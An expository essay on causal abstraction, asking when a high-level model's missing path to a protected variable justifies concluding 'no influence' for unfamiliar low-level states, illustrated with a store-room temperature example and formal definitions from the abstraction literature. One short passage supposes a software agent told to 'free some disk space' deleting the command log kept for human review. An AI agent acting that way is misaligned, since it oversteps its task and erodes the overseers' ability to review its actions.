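# When a high-level causal model shows no influence but a new low-level state has one

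## Causal models, levels of description and protected variables

A causal model describes mathematically how the quantities in a system depend on one another and how the others would respond if someone changed one from outside. The same system usually has several such models, some more detailed than others. A coarse model of a gas might use its temperature and pressure, while a finer one would use the position and speed of every molecule. The coarse model is far easier to work with, but it leaves out details, so a statement such as "changing this will not affect that" can hold in the model even though it is false of the system.

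For example, a store room has four zones with temperatures z1 to z4, in °C, and the manager sees only their mean, T. On Monday every zone is at 20, so T is 20. On Tuesday zones 1 to 3 are at 10 and zone 4 is at 50, so T is again 20. The stock in zone 4 spoils if z4 exceeds 30, so it spoils on Tuesday even though the manager sees the same reading as on Monday.

The manager had some reason to think T did not matter. Engineers had checked the room in states where T was between 15 and 25 and every zone was within 2 degrees of T. In those states z4 never exceeds 27 and nothing spoils, so they drew a diagram with no arrow from T to the stock.

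### The parts of a causal model

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) defines a structural causal model using exogenous variables, endogenous variables and a set of equations. Factors outside the model determine the values of the exogenous variables, and each endogenous variable has its own equation that determines its value. Every variable has a range, the set of values it can take. A context assigns a value to every exogenous variable.

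For the store room, let the exogenous variables be the outside temperature w and the dial settings d1 to d4 of four heaters. The endogenous variables are the heat h1 to h4 that each heater adds (in degrees), the zone temperatures z1 to z4, and the state of the stock S, which is 0 for sound and 1 for spoiled. The equations are:

- h_i = d_i, for each zone i
- z_i = w + h_i, for each zone i
- S = 1 if z4 > 30, and S = 0 otherwise

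In the low-level model, Monday's context is w = 10 with every dial at 10, and Tuesday's is w = 10 with dials at 0, 0, 0 and 40. The equations determine every other value from the context. The high-level model has only two variables, T and S. T ranges from 15 to 25, and the equation for S is a constant, which means that the stock is always sound. A richer version might let S depend on the age of the stock, but T would still not appear in the equation.

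An intervention sets a variable to a value and overrides whatever normally determines it. Formally, we replace that variable's equation with the chosen value and leave every other equation alone. If somebody uses a brazier to bring zone 4 to 31 °C, z4 = 31 replaces the equation z4 = w + h4, and the equation for S now yields 1. The heater's output h4 does not change, because intervening on a variable affects only its effects and gives no new information about its causes. Beckers and Halpern also attach to each model a set of allowed interventions, the ones its user cares about or can carry out. In the store room, these might be turns of a master dial that adjusts all four heaters together.

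Y depends on X in a context if, for some setting of the remaining endogenous variables, the equation for Y gives different results for some pair of values x and x′ of X. S depends on z4 because 27 gives 0 and 31 gives 1. In every pair the engineers ever saw, such as 20 and 27, both values give the same result, so they would have found no dependence of S on z4 from their records alone.

The model's graph has an arrow from X to Y whenever X appears in the equation for Y. A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way, such as h4 → z4 → S. The descendants of X are the variables that can be reached from X by a directed path. No directed path leads from z1 to S, because z1 appears in no other variable's equation.

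### What an absent path licenses

If the graph has no loops and the context stays fixed, intervening on X can change only X and its descendants. To prove this, we go through the variables in an order that places each one after those its equation uses. Suppose we reach a variable Y that is neither X nor a descendant of X. The intervention left Y's equation unchanged. None of the equation's inputs is X or a descendant of X, since otherwise Y would be a descendant too, so they all still have their old values. Y therefore keeps its value as well. Galles and Pearl (1997), in *Axioms of causal relevance*, illustrate this with five variables: the season, rain, a sprinkler, the wetness of the pavement and its slipperiness. Turning the sprinkler on can change wetness and slipperiness, but not the season or rain.

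The argument did not depend on the particular value to which X was set, so it covers every context and every value in the range of X, including values that nobody has tried. By definition, an arrow requires only one setting in which X makes a difference, so leaving the arrow out denies that any such setting exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) likewise treats the missing arrows of a graph as claims about the world. A single observation can refute such a claim, but no finite number of observations in which X makes no difference can establish it without some further reason to think that the untried values behave like the tried ones.

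Saying that no directed path runs from X to Y is a stronger claim than saying that X has no total effect on Y. *A review of some recent advances in causal inference* (2015) explains that in a linear model, the total effect is found by multiplying the coefficients along each directed path and adding the results. The effect is zero if there are no paths, but it can also be zero because the paths cancel. Suppose X raises Y by 6 units directly and lowers it by 6 through an intermediate variable. An experimenter who varies X will see no change in Y until a change in the intermediate mechanism ends the cancellation. Galles and Pearl need to rule out such coincidences, so they assume stability, meaning that no irrelevance would disappear if the individual processes in the system changed their nature. Without this assumption, their probabilistic notion of irrelevance supports only two trivial axioms.

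Feedback is one of two limits on the inference that apply even when everything in the graph is correct. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, show that graphs with loops lose their plain causal reading. In one of their examples, the equations are x1 = 0 and x2 = x2. No arrow runs from x1 to x2, but any value of x2 satisfies its equation, so the model allows x2 to take a different value each time someone resets x1. A thermostat would add a loop to the store room's graph, because the heater and the temperature would affect each other. With fixed dials there is no loop, so the reasoning above applies.

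The other limit is that a causal model depends on assumptions about the variables it leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a gas grill, whose equations link the knob, the igniter, the flame and the meat. The equations leave out oxygen, and the modeller assumes there is enough of it. In general, the modeller assumes that omitted variables have values that make the equations appropriate. The low-level store-room model relies on assumptions of this sort. It contains no path from z1 to S, which is correct for ordinary heating, but a fire in zone 1 would soon reach zone 4 through the partition.

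### Protected variables

A protected variable is one that an action, or a new state of the system, must not affect. The causal formalism does not mark such variables. People choose which ones to protect, then look for reasons to believe that the protection holds. One common reason is a no-path claim, which is a claim that the high-level graph has no directed path from a given variable to the protected one.

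In a nuclear power plant, a control system keeps the reactor running as the operators wish, and a protection system shuts it down in an emergency. Whether that shutdown happens when it should is a protected variable, and faults in the control system should have no path to it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has written this into its requirements. Its *Criteria for Safety Systems* (1996) refers designers to General Design Criteria that include the protection system's independence and its separation from control. NRC guidance is more relaxed for facilities that generate no power, such as research reactors, on the principle that most of them can pose an acceptably small risk without this separation. How much protection a variable gets depends partly on a judgement about what would happen if the protection failed.

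For an AI system, the protected variable might be whether the operator's stop control works, or the contents of a stored record. For example, a software agent may run commands on a company's computers, with a log of those commands kept for people to review later. A developer may argue that the agent is safe to use partly because the task it receives has no causal path to past entries in the log. At the level of tasks, "free some disk space" is a single action, but on the machine it could mean deleting old downloads or deleting the log.

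It matters which notion of "no influence" one applies to such a variable. Galles and Pearl distinguish a probabilistic version, in which changing X cannot change the probability of Y, from a deterministic one, in which changing X cannot change Y in any state of the world. The two versions give different answers in a small model from Bongers and colleagues. Let x2 equal x1 times e, where x1 is 1 or −1 and e is a fair coin toss with the same two values. Switching x1 from 1 to −1 flips x2 every time. But x2 is 1 half the time whichever value x1 has, so no table of frequencies for x2 would show the influence. Averages can miss even more. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain*, point out that an intervention can change how uncertain Y is without changing its average, in which case a measure based on averages gives an effect of zero.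 The owner of the stock wants to know whether this stock will spoil, so they need the deterministic version.

### New values and new realisations

A high-level model summarises a low-level one through an abstraction map, which assigns a high-level state to each low-level state. For temperature in the store room, the map takes the mean of the four zones. A realisation of a high-level value is a low-level state that the map sends to that value. T = 20 has infinitely many realisations, including Monday's (20, 20, 20, 20) and Tuesday's (10, 10, 10, 50). The validated domain is the set of low-level states and interventions for which somebody has shown, by proof or testing, that the two models agree. The engineers' validated domain contains only realisations in which all four zones are at nearly the same temperature.

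A state can therefore be new in two quite different ways.

| Zone temperatures (°C) | T | Stock | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| (19, 21, 20, 20) | 20 | sound | nothing |
| (35, 35, 35, 35) | 35 | spoiled | the value of T |
| (50, 10, 10, 10) | 20 | sound | the realisation of T |
| (10, 10, 10, 50) | 20 | spoiled | the realisation of T |

A T of 35 is outside the high-level model's range. The model does not cover such a state, but an alarm on the manager's display could detect it. An unrecorded mean of 17.3 is less of a worry, because it lies inside the range and the limit of 2 degrees on each zone guarantees that z4 stays below 30. When an unfamiliar realisation produces a T of 20, the display shows a completely ordinary reading. An alarm based on T alone cannot distinguish the last two rows of the table from the first, although one of those two states is harmless and the other ruins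 the stock. At a mean of 20, z4 exceeds 30 exactly when the other three zones average less than about 16.7 °C, and T carries no information about whether they do.

Beckers and Halpern warn against this sort of summary. They say that several variables should not be merged into their sum if settings with equal sums lead to different outcomes. But the engineers had never seen equal means lead to different outcomes, so the mean was a good summary of the states they had tested.

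Scientists often build models of this kind. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) use the example of El Niño, which climate scientists conventionally define by an average temperature deviation over a rectangular region of the Pacific. The underlying variables are wind speeds and sea temperatures at many points on a grid. The researchers who built the high-level climate model required an intervention on its wind variable to have a well-defined effect, however it was carried out on the underlying winds. The store-room model fails that requirement once the heaters can differ, because "set T to 20" then has no single effect on the stock.

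Appealing to what counts as an intervention does not help the model much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an intervention on X must not reach Y by a route that bypasses X. For example, if giving patients a drug helps them only because they expect to recover, the drug itself has done nothing. One might argue by the same rule that Tuesday's heat reached the stock through zone 4 and T had no part in it. But T is nothing over and above the four zones, and nobody can change it without changing at least one of them. Even if the argument keeps the no-path claim technically true, the claim is no longer a reason to expect sound stock.

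According to the same entry, a statement of the form "if an intervention set X to x, Y would be y" is true only if all such interventions would have that result, or at least all those within the background circumstances in which the model is supposed to hold. Without that qualification, one spoiled crate is enough to make "if T were set to 20, the stock would be sound" false, but with it the statement can be true, provided that the background circumstances include near-equal zones. A small spread between the zones is then an unstated condition on which the equations rest, as oxygen is for the grill. Unlike the oxygen condition, however, this one concerns the same variables that T summarises, and we cannot tell from T when it fails.

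In the case examined here, a high-level model has no path from some variable to a protected variable, and tests have supported the model. The system then enters a state whose high-level values are familiar but whose low-level realisation is not. Does the conclusion of "no influence" still hold, and what would we need to know about the low-level system to justify it?

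## When one causal model counts as an exact abstraction of another

To know whether a conclusion carries over from a high-level model to the system, we need a standard for when the high-level and low-level models agree. Researchers have proposed several, and the store-room model with no arrow from T to the stock meets some and fails others. Each standard compares two ways of reaching a high-level state. We can intervene in the low-level model and summarise the outcome, or we can translate the intervention into high-level terms and carry it out in the high-level model. If both give the same state, the models agree about that intervention. The standards differ in which interventions and contexts they cover, and in how freely the modeller can choose the translation.

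### Exact transformations

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, proposed the weakest of these standards, which they call an exact transformation. Their models attach probabilities to contexts, so an intervention leads to a probability distribution over states. A high-level model is an exact transformation of a low-level one under an abstraction map τ if there is some map ω, from the allowed low-level interventions to the allowed high-level ones, such that for every allowed low-level intervention i:

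τ(P_L^i) = P_H^ω(i)

P_L^i is the distribution over low-level states after the intervention i, and τ(P_L^i) is the distribution we get by summarising each of those states with τ. The right-hand side is the distribution over high-level states after the translated intervention ω(i).

The map ω has to meet two conditions. Every allowed high-level intervention must be the translation of at least one low-level intervention, so that "set T to 20" corresponds to something a person could do in the room. ω must also preserve order. If one intervention includes every setting made by another, its translation must include every setting made by the other's translation. Rubenstein and colleagues show why with a model in which Y is the sum of X1 and X2, and X1 is normally 1. An ω that breaks this second condition could translate "set X2 to 0" as "set Y to 1", and "set both to 0" as "set Y to 0". All the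 distributions would match. But someone who has fixed X2 can then fix X1 too, whereas in the high-level model they would have to undo the first setting of Y before making the second.

The definition covers only the allowed interventions, so whether a model is exact depends on which interventions are allowed. Rubenstein and colleagues prove, for example, that averaging can be exact in a linear model. Suppose n causes influence m effects, and the allowed interventions set all the causes at once, all the effects at once, or both. If a one-unit rise in any of the causes adds the same amount a to the total of the effects, then the average effect is an/m times the average cause, plus noise, and the model of the two averages is exact. Similarly, if every zone of the store room lost heat through the roof at the same rate, T would be enough to predict the total loss. T is not enough to predict z4,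 because three of the zones contribute nothing to it. Rubenstein and colleagues warn that their exact transformations would stop being exact if the modeller allowed larger sets of interventions.

A high-level model can also leave out variables. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that we can drop variables that affect nothing else in the model and, if the model has no loops, variables that no allowed intervention acts on. So if no allowed intervention sets the heater outputs h1 to h4 directly, we can remove them and write z_i = w + d_i.

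We could remove the stock too, because nothing else in the room depends on it. A model with only T is an exact transformation of the room, and its graph has no path to the stock because the stock is not in it. Exactness guarantees agreement only about the variables that τ keeps, so we can't infer anything from a missing path about a protected variable that the abstraction has dropped.

### Uniform transformations and the commuting condition

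Beckers and Halpern objected that exact transformations can link models that have nothing in common. Suppose two arbitrary models each have one context with probability 1 and allow only the empty intervention, which leaves all the equations unchanged. Each model then ends up in a single state. If τ maps every state of one model to the final state of the other, the condition for an exact transformation holds, and the same construction works in the opposite direction. The differences between the models don't affect the result because the chosen distributions give no weight to any other context.

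A uniform transformation removes this freedom. For every distribution over low-level contexts, there must be some distribution over high-level contexts that makes the transformation exact. Beckers and Halpern prove that, if the allowed interventions are countable, this amounts to requiring a map τ_U between contexts such that, for every low-level context u and every allowed low-level intervention i:

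τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i))

The probabilities have disappeared, and the condition now concerns single states. Its symbols have these meanings:

- u is a low-level context, such as Monday's outside temperature and dial settings.
- i is an allowed low-level intervention.
- M_L(u, i) is the state that the low-level equations produce when somebody carries out i in context u.
- τ is the abstraction map, which turns that state into a high-level one.
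- τ_U(u) is the high-level context that corresponds to u.
- ω(i) is the high-level intervention that corresponds to i.
- M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) is the state that the high-level equations produce.

This is the commuting condition. Intervening and then abstracting must give the same result as abstracting and then intervening. Suppose somebody sets the zones to 19, 21, 20 and 20 on Monday. Under the low-level equations the stock stays sound, and τ summarises the result as T = 20 and S = 0. If we abstract first, ω turns the intervention into "set T to 20", and the high-level model also gives T = 20 and S = 0. If the two results differed, the distance between them would be the abstraction error, on which Beckers and colleagues base their approximate version of abstraction.

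The problem with distributions is specific to how the 2017 definition uses them. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) replaces structural equations with a more general probabilistic formalism and also requires interventions and abstraction to commute. It imposes that requirement independently of the probabilities, so the choice of distribution cannot hide a difference between the models.

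### Letting the abstraction map fix the interventions

Under a uniform transformation the modeller can still choose ω, and a bad choice can hide a causal influence. Beckers and Halpern show this with two models, M1 and M2, of the binary variables X1 and X2. In M1, the context determines X1, and X2 copies X1. In M2, the context determines both variables, and neither affects the other. M1 is like a lamp wired to follow another lamp, and M2 is like two lamps with separate switches. The allowed interventions in M1 set only X1, while those in M2 set both variables to the same value.

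Let τ leave every state as it is, and let ω translate "set X1 to 1" as "set both to 1". Both lamps end up on in either model, whatever the context, so the commuting condition holds. It also holds when we swap the models' roles. Each model is a uniform transformation of the other, even though M1 has an arrow from X1 to X2 and M2 has none. This time the intervention map hides the difference, because it includes the arrow's effect in the translated intervention. Anyone who used M2's graph to reason about M1 would wrongly conclude that X1 cannot affect X2.

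Beckers and Halpern's remedy is to let τ determine ω. If τ leaves states unchanged, then "set X1 to 1" should translate as itself. For the general case, write Rst(x) for the set of all low-level states in which the variables X have the values x, whether or not the equations would ever produce those states. Write Rst(y) for the corresponding set of high-level states in which Y has the values y. Then:

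ω_τ(X ← x) = Y ← y whenever τ(Rst(x)) = Rst(y)

To translate a low-level intervention, we apply τ to every low-level state compatible with it. If the results are exactly the high-level states in which certain variables have certain values, ω_τ maps the low-level intervention to the high-level intervention that sets those variables to those values. At most one high-level intervention can fit. If none fits, ω_τ is undefined for that low-level intervention.

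Their voting example shows how a low-level intervention can lack a high-level counterpart. Ninety-nine people vote on a proposition after a campaign that may run either or both of two advertisements. The high-level model sorts the voters into three groups of 33 and keeps the number of yes votes in each group and which side won. Fixing all 33 votes in a group fixes the group's total, so that intervention has a counterpart. If we fix only one vote as a yes, the total can still be anything from 1 to 33. This intervention has no counterpart, because a high-level intervention either sets the total to a single value or leaves it free to range from 0 to 33.

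Setting zone 1 of the store room to 10 °C has no counterpart either if the zone temperatures have limits. If each zone can be anywhere from 0 to 50, T can then be anywhere from 2.5 to 40. Without limits, T could still take every value, so ω_τ would translate "set zone 1 to 10" as "do nothing", although the intervention usually changes T. Beckers and Halpern run into the same problem in a model that summarises an object's velocity, height and mass as kinetic and potential energy. Fixing the mass leaves every combination of energies possible, so it translates as the empty intervention. They solve this by disallowing interventions that set only the mass.

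A τ-abstraction must satisfy the commuting condition with ω_τ in place of a freely chosen ω, and its allowed high-level interventions must be exactly the translations of the allowed low-level ones. Both τ and τ_U must also be surjective, so every high-level state corresponds to at least one low-level state, and every high-level context to at least one low-level context. Otherwise the high-level model could contain an extra switch that is on in every state τ reaches, and the model's equations could be arbitrary when the switch is off. A τ-abstraction covers every context, but the modeller still decides which of the translatable interventions to allow.

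### Strong and constructive abstraction

A strong τ-abstraction removes that choice too. It allows every low-level intervention that ω_τ can translate, and the translations must include every possible high-level intervention. Some sensible models fail this test. Beckers and Halpern describe a 100-by-100 grid of black and white pixels, with two high-level variables that count the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. The halves overlap, so the counts can't differ by more than 2,500, and setting one can restrict the other. They classify the model as a τ-abstraction but not a strong one.

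A constructive abstraction is a strong abstraction in which the low-level variables divide into non-overlapping groups and τ computes each high-level variable from its own group. One further group may hold the variables that the abstraction drops. The voting model becomes constructive once we allow the extra interventions, because the result depends only on the vote totals. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) describes a simpler case, in which several levels of a treatment become a single value, "treated". This is a constructive abstraction as long as each individual would have the same outcome at every merged level.

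Beckers and Halpern expected this to be the most common kind of abstraction in practice, and *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) calls it the most common type. They also conjectured, without proof, that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps under a few minor technical conditions. Wentworth, in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, doubted this. He first offered a model of a fluid made of moving particles as a counterexample, but withdrew it because it was not a τ-abstraction. He then proposed another counterexample, a low-level model that scrambles the order of its variables. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) also presents strong abstractions that are not constructive. This dispute does not affect the store room example, because its four zones contribute only to T.

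Taken literally, the strong definition can rule out an abstraction just because it drops a variable. Suppose we keep the heaters in the low-level model and let τ ignore them. Fixing h4 at 40 doesn't restrict the values of T and S that τ could return, because Rst includes states that break the equations, so ω_τ translates it as the empty intervention. But in the low-level model the extra heat raises z4, which raises T, so the commuting condition fails. This failure has nothing to do with uneven temperatures, so to test T fairly we have to remove the heaters in a separate step first, assuming that nobody intervenes on them.

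### What the definitions imply for the store room

With the heaters removed, the outside temperature ranges from 0 to 10 and each dial from 0 to 40, so every zone lies between 0 and 50. Beckers and Halpern require τ to assign a high-level state to every low-level state, so T must also range from 0 to 50. Under the equation for S, the stock is still sound at every value of T. We call a setting of all four zones well mixed if it lies in the engineers' validated domain.

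| Definition | Contexts covered | Low-level interventions allowed | Model with no arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact transformation | one distribution, all of it on dials that give well-mixed zones | the empty one and well-mixed settings | accepted |
| Uniform transformation | all | the empty one and well-mixed settings | rejected |
| Uniform transformation or τ-abstraction | all | well-mixed settings only | accepted |
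| Strong or constructive abstraction | all | all that ω_τ can translate | rejected |

The empty intervention matters because, when nobody intervenes, the dials decide the temperatures. The contexts include Tuesday's dial settings, which spoil the stock. If we allow only well-mixed settings, every intervention holds the four zones at nearly equal temperatures, so the dials no longer matter. Both models then give S = 0, and the model with no arrow is provably an exact abstraction of the room.

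Under strong abstraction, the allowed interventions include the setting (10, 10, 10, 50). Because it fixes all four zones, ω_τ can translate it, giving "set T to 20". But (20, 20, 20, 20) has the same translation, so the high-level model would have to give both S = 0 and S = 1 for the same intervention in the same context, which is impossible. Adding an arrow from T to S does not help. No equation for the stock in terms of T can pass, because the stock depends on information that T omits. For example, "spoiled if T exceeds 30" would be right for a room at a uniform 35 °C but still wrong about Tuesday. A model with z4 as a separate variable alongside the mean of the other three zones would pass.

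Beckers and Halpern believe that the weaker definitions suit some applications better. A commenter on Wentworth's review argues that an abstraction of temperature need not behave well when someone freezes half the room and burns the other half so that the average balances out. The commenter is probably right if the manager only wants to estimate the heating bill. The case is different when the model supports a no-path claim about a protected variable, because the weaker definitions justify the missing arrow only for the interventions on the modeller's list, and that list need not include everything that can happen in the room.

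### Restatements from 2025 and 2026

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) restates the theory for neural networks, where researchers know every low-level equation and can set every variable precisely. Its models contain no probabilities. The paper shows that the map behind any constructive abstraction can be built from three operations: marginalisation removes variables, variable merge combines several variables into one while keeping all their values, and value merge treats different values of a variable as the same.

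In the store room, we would remove the heaters, bundle the four temperatures into a list, and replace the list with its mean. The model is still correct after the bundling, because the stock depends on the fourth entry of the list and the graph has an arrow from the list to the stock. It becomes wrong only when we take the mean, because (20, 20, 20, 20) and (10, 10, 10, 50) both become 20.

Geiger and colleagues also depart from Beckers and Halpern by allowing partial maps, which leave some low-level states without a high-level value. When they analyse a network, they define the map for its internal variables only on values that some input produces. An engineer could likewise define T only for well-mixed states. With Monday's dials as the default input, the model with no arrow would then count as a constructive abstraction, because (10, 10, 10, 50) would have no translation. On Tuesday, T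 would be undefined, but the manager's display would still read 20, because it averages the four temperatures whatever they are. The manager can rely on a proof that uses the partial map only if someone, or some device, checks that the map applies to the current state.

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) restates the definitions in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how processes combine. It treats a model as a way to answer queries, such as how the outputs depend on the inputs when someone fixes certain variables. An exact transformation starts from particular low-level interventions, such as setting the zones to (20, 20, 20, 20), and may leave some of them without a high-level match. A constructive abstraction starts from the high-level query "fix T" and matches it with "fix z1 to z4", without specifying any values. The answers to the two queries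 must agree for every set of zone values, so the modeller cannot leave out (10, 10, 10, 50).

In practice, researchers often cannot test arbitrary values. Lorenz and Tull therefore include a weaker notion, interchange abstraction, which covers only the values that the low-level model produces on some input. For the store room, it would cover Tuesday's temperatures, which the dials can produce, but not (0, 0, 0, 50), because zone 4 reaches 50 only when it is 10 °C outside, and then no zone can be colder than 10.

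Lorenz and Tull also propose a stronger notion, mechanism-level abstraction, which matches each high-level equation with a set of low-level equations instead of comparing only the results of interventions. This would be a natural standard for no-path claims, because an arrow is a claim about a single equation, but they leave open how often typical abstractions meet it.

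## The argument from "no path" to "no influence", premise by premise

The manager sees no arrow from T to the stock in a diagram and concludes that the stock is safe in a state nobody has tested. We can write out this inference in full using the definitions of abstraction. Let X be a high-level variable such as T, and Y the protected variable, such as the state of the stock. Let A be a set of pairs, each containing a context and a low-level intervention. We say a state lies in A if one of these pairs produces it.

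1. The high-level graph has no directed path from X to Y.
2. The high-level model is an abstraction of the low-level model over A.
3. The low-level model is complete: it contains every variable and mechanism that bears on Y.
4. The new state is covered: it lies in A.
5. The high-level Y is fine enough: it records every change in Y that matters.

Therefore, the way in which the new state realises X cannot affect Y in any way that matters.

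### The part that can be proved

Take one context u and two low-level interventions i and j. Each sets the variables that X summarises, and nothing else. The abstraction map sends i to "set X to x" and j to "set X to x′". Suppose that (u, i) and (u, j) both lie in A, and write [s]_Y for the value of Y in a high-level state s. Then:

[τ(M_L(u, i))]_Y = [M_H(τ_U(u), X ← x)]_Y, by the commuting condition

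= [M_H(τ_U(u), X ← x′)]_Y, because no path leads from X to Y

= [τ(M_L(u, j))]_Y, by the commuting condition again.

So every covered realisation of X gives the same high-level Y in a given context. For example, setting the zones to (19, 21, 20, 20) or to (23, 24, 22, 23) on Monday must leave the stock in the same condition, because both settings are well mixed.

The middle step is unnecessary when x and x′ are equal. Two realisations of T = 20 have the same translation, so the commuting condition alone implies that they give the same S, whatever arrows the graph contains. The missing arrow matters only when we compare different values of T. If an unfamiliar realisation of a familiar value causes damage, one of the premises other than the first must be false.

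The proof relies on two conditions. First, the intervention i must translate as setting X alone. The two lamps showed that a freely chosen translation does not guarantee this. Second, the context must stay the same. If a delivery lets warm air in through the door and brings older stock, T and S may both change although neither affects the other. The proof excludes an influence of X on Y, but not a common cause.

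The proof is only about the two models. We need completeness to draw conclusions about the actual room from the low-level model, and a fine enough Y to infer "nothing bad has happened" from "S is 0". Each of the last three premises can fail while the other four hold.

### Heat that the low-level model leaves out

Suppose the manager replaces the four heaters with infrared lamps and adjusts them until the air in every zone is at 20 °C. The engineers tested that combination of zone temperatures, so the state is covered. But infrared lamps heat solid objects directly, and the crates under the fourth lamp reach 45 °C. The stock spoils, but the low-level model gives S = 0 because it calculates S from the air temperature z4. The high-level model also gives 0, so the two models are consistent with each other but wrong about the room.

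An equation can also stop being true without any new source of heat. Perhaps the limit of 30 °C applies only to crates with an intact insulating lining, and stock in a crate with a damaged lining spoils above 18 °C. If damp damages the lining, the correct equation becomes "S = 1 if z4 > 18", and the stock spoils in a room at a uniform 20 °C. We could also describe the lining as a variable that the engineers omitted because it had never changed, but the low-level model is incomplete under either description.

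This failure is the hardest to notice. Someone with an accurate thermometer in each zone would find nothing unusual in either case, because every quantity in the model has a familiar value. To detect the failure, they would have to measure something outside the model, such as the temperature inside a crate.

### A realisation outside the covered set

For Tuesday's state, (10, 10, 10, 50), only coverage fails, because the zones are up to 30 degrees away from their mean and the engineers allowed 2. The low-level model contains everything relevant, and its equation for the stock is correct. Given Tuesday's temperatures, it predicts that the stock will spoil. The high-level model is an abstraction over the well-mixed settings, as the engineers claimed.

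Beckers and Halpern give an example in which the same failure connects two high-level variables. Their low-level model has three independent variables, X1, X2 and X3, each either 0 or 1. The high-level variable Y1 is 1 if X1 or X3 is 1, and Y2 is 1 if X2 or X3 is 1. Y1 and Y2 could be two pumps, with X1 and X2 as their own switches and X3 as a master switch that starts both. The high-level model treats the pumps as independent, with no arrow between them. Starting the first pump with its own switch doesn't affect the second, but starting it with the master switch starts the second too.

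The high-level model here isn't a strong abstraction, but Beckers and Halpern recover an ordinary τ-abstraction by allowing only interventions that hold X3 at 0. The claim that one pump has no influence on the other is then correct as long as the master switch is left off. Someone who sees only that the first pump is running can't tell whether the switch is off.

### Damage that the high-level variable does not record

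For the last premise, suppose the stock is a medicine that slowly loses potency in warm air. It ends up with 100% of its potency at 20 °C or below, and 2 percentage points less for each degree above that. Under the regulations it is usable if it keeps at least 80%, so the limit for zone 4 is 30 °C. The low-level model now includes potency, and the abstraction map turns any potency of 80% or more into S = 0.

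A room at a uniform 24.5 °C and a room at (24, 24, 24, 26) °C both have T = 24.5 and are well mixed, so both are covered. The medicine keeps 91% of its potency in the first room and 88% in the second. The high-level model correctly gives S = 0 for both, because the medicine is usable. But a hospital that requires at least 90% potency would accept the first batch and refuse the second.

The effect was present throughout the engineers' tests, so it did not require an unfamiliar state. The engineers missed it because they recorded only whether the stock was usable, and more tests of the same kind would not have helped. Whether the loss of 3 points matters depends on what the owner of the stock wanted to protect, which is not a question about causation. The choice of S settled it before anyone drew a graph.

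### Dormant paths and changed mechanisms

The low-level graph already contained the path h4 → z4 → S on Monday, and no equation of the low-level model changed between Monday and Tuesday. On Monday, too, the stock would have spoiled if z4 had exceeded 30. In the validated states z4 lies between 13 and 27, and the equation for S gives 0 throughout that interval. A dormant path is a low-level dependence like this one, which has no effect in any validated state but has one in some other state.

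*Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks* (Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues, 1996) formally describes dependences that hold in some circumstances and not in others. A Bayesian network is a graph with a table for each variable, which lists the variable's probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the variables with arrows into it. In the paper's example, X has three parents, U, V and W, each true or false, so its table has eight rows. When U is true, the probability of X is the same whatever V and W are, so four of the rows are identical and five different distributions are enough to fill the table. The graph can't show this, because it must include an arrow from V to X if V makes a difference in any row.

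Their definition covers such cases. X is independent of Y in the context c, given Z, if

P(X | Z, c, Y) = P(X | Z, c) whenever P(Y, Z, c) > 0.

Here a context is an assignment of values to some variables in the network, whereas Beckers and Halpern use the word for the exogenous variables. If a variable is independent of one of its parents in the context c, the arrow between them is vacuous in c. We can find other independences in c by deleting all the vacuous arrows and applying the usual graphical test for independence to the remaining graph. Boutilier and colleagues prove that every independence found this way holds, and that the procedure is, in a sense, the best we can do from the structure alone.

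In the store room, suppose a duct runs from heater 1 to zone 4, with a flap that is either shut (f = 0) or open (f = 1). The equation for zone 4 becomes z4 = w + h4 + f × h1/2. While the flap is shut, the arrow from h1 to z4 is vacuous, and turning heater 1 up to 40 has no effect on the stock. If it is 10 °C outside and heater 4 adds 10 degrees, zone 4 stays at 20. Once the flap opens, heater 1 adds another 20 degrees to zone 4 and the stock spoils. If the engineers did all their tests with the flap shut, the path from heater 1 to the stock was dormant during those tests.

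Tuesday's case is slightly different, because the variable with the unfamiliar value is z4 itself rather than another variable that switches on z4's effect. Boutilier and colleagues also note that we can write any table compactly by dividing the parents' possible values into regions that each give a single distribution. The stock's table has two such regions, z4 ≤ 30 and z4 > 30, and the engineers tested only values in the first.

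The definition applies only "whenever P(Y, Z, c) > 0". In the engineers' records, a z4 above 30 has probability zero, so those records alone could show no dependence of S on z4. The ordinary definition of independence has the same condition, so it also counts S and z4 as independent in those records.

*Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts* (2025) distinguishes two ways an arrow can disappear from a causal graph. A change is physical if, for particular values of a context variable, the mechanism is constant in one of its inputs. It is descriptive if the mechanism still responds to that input but the data are concentrated where the response is flat or nearly flat. The flap produces a physical change, because z4 does not depend on h1 when the flap is shut. Setting the four dials evenly produces a descriptive change, because the stock still responds to z4 but no recorded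 state is hot enough to show it.

*Causal discovery with endogenous context variables* (2024) defines separate graphs for these two notions. The descriptive graph contains the relations that appear among the states observed in a given context, while the physical graph represents differences in the mechanisms. Both differ from the union graph, which is the causal graph in the standard sense. *Causal Modeling in Multi-Context Systems* (2024) proves that the union graph always contains the descriptive graph, but it may also contain arrows that are missing from a graph based on one context's data. The manager reads the engineers' diagram, which is a descriptive graph, as if it were the union graph.

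Whether a path "opens" also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the model leaves out the flap, opening it looks like a change in the equation for zone 4, and a new path seems to appear. A model that includes the flap already has the arrow before the flap opens. *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery* discusses the context-sufficiency assumption, which requires context variables expressive enough to make every change physical. For the store room, an extra variable indicating whether z4 is above 30 would do this.

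A dormant path still differs in practice from a mechanism that has changed in a way the model doesn't include. The low-level equations already contain the dormant path, so an engineer who has them can find it in advance by calculating S for temperatures above 27 °C. The equations don't include the torn lining, so they will still predict sound stock at 20 °C, however carefully the engineer analyses them.

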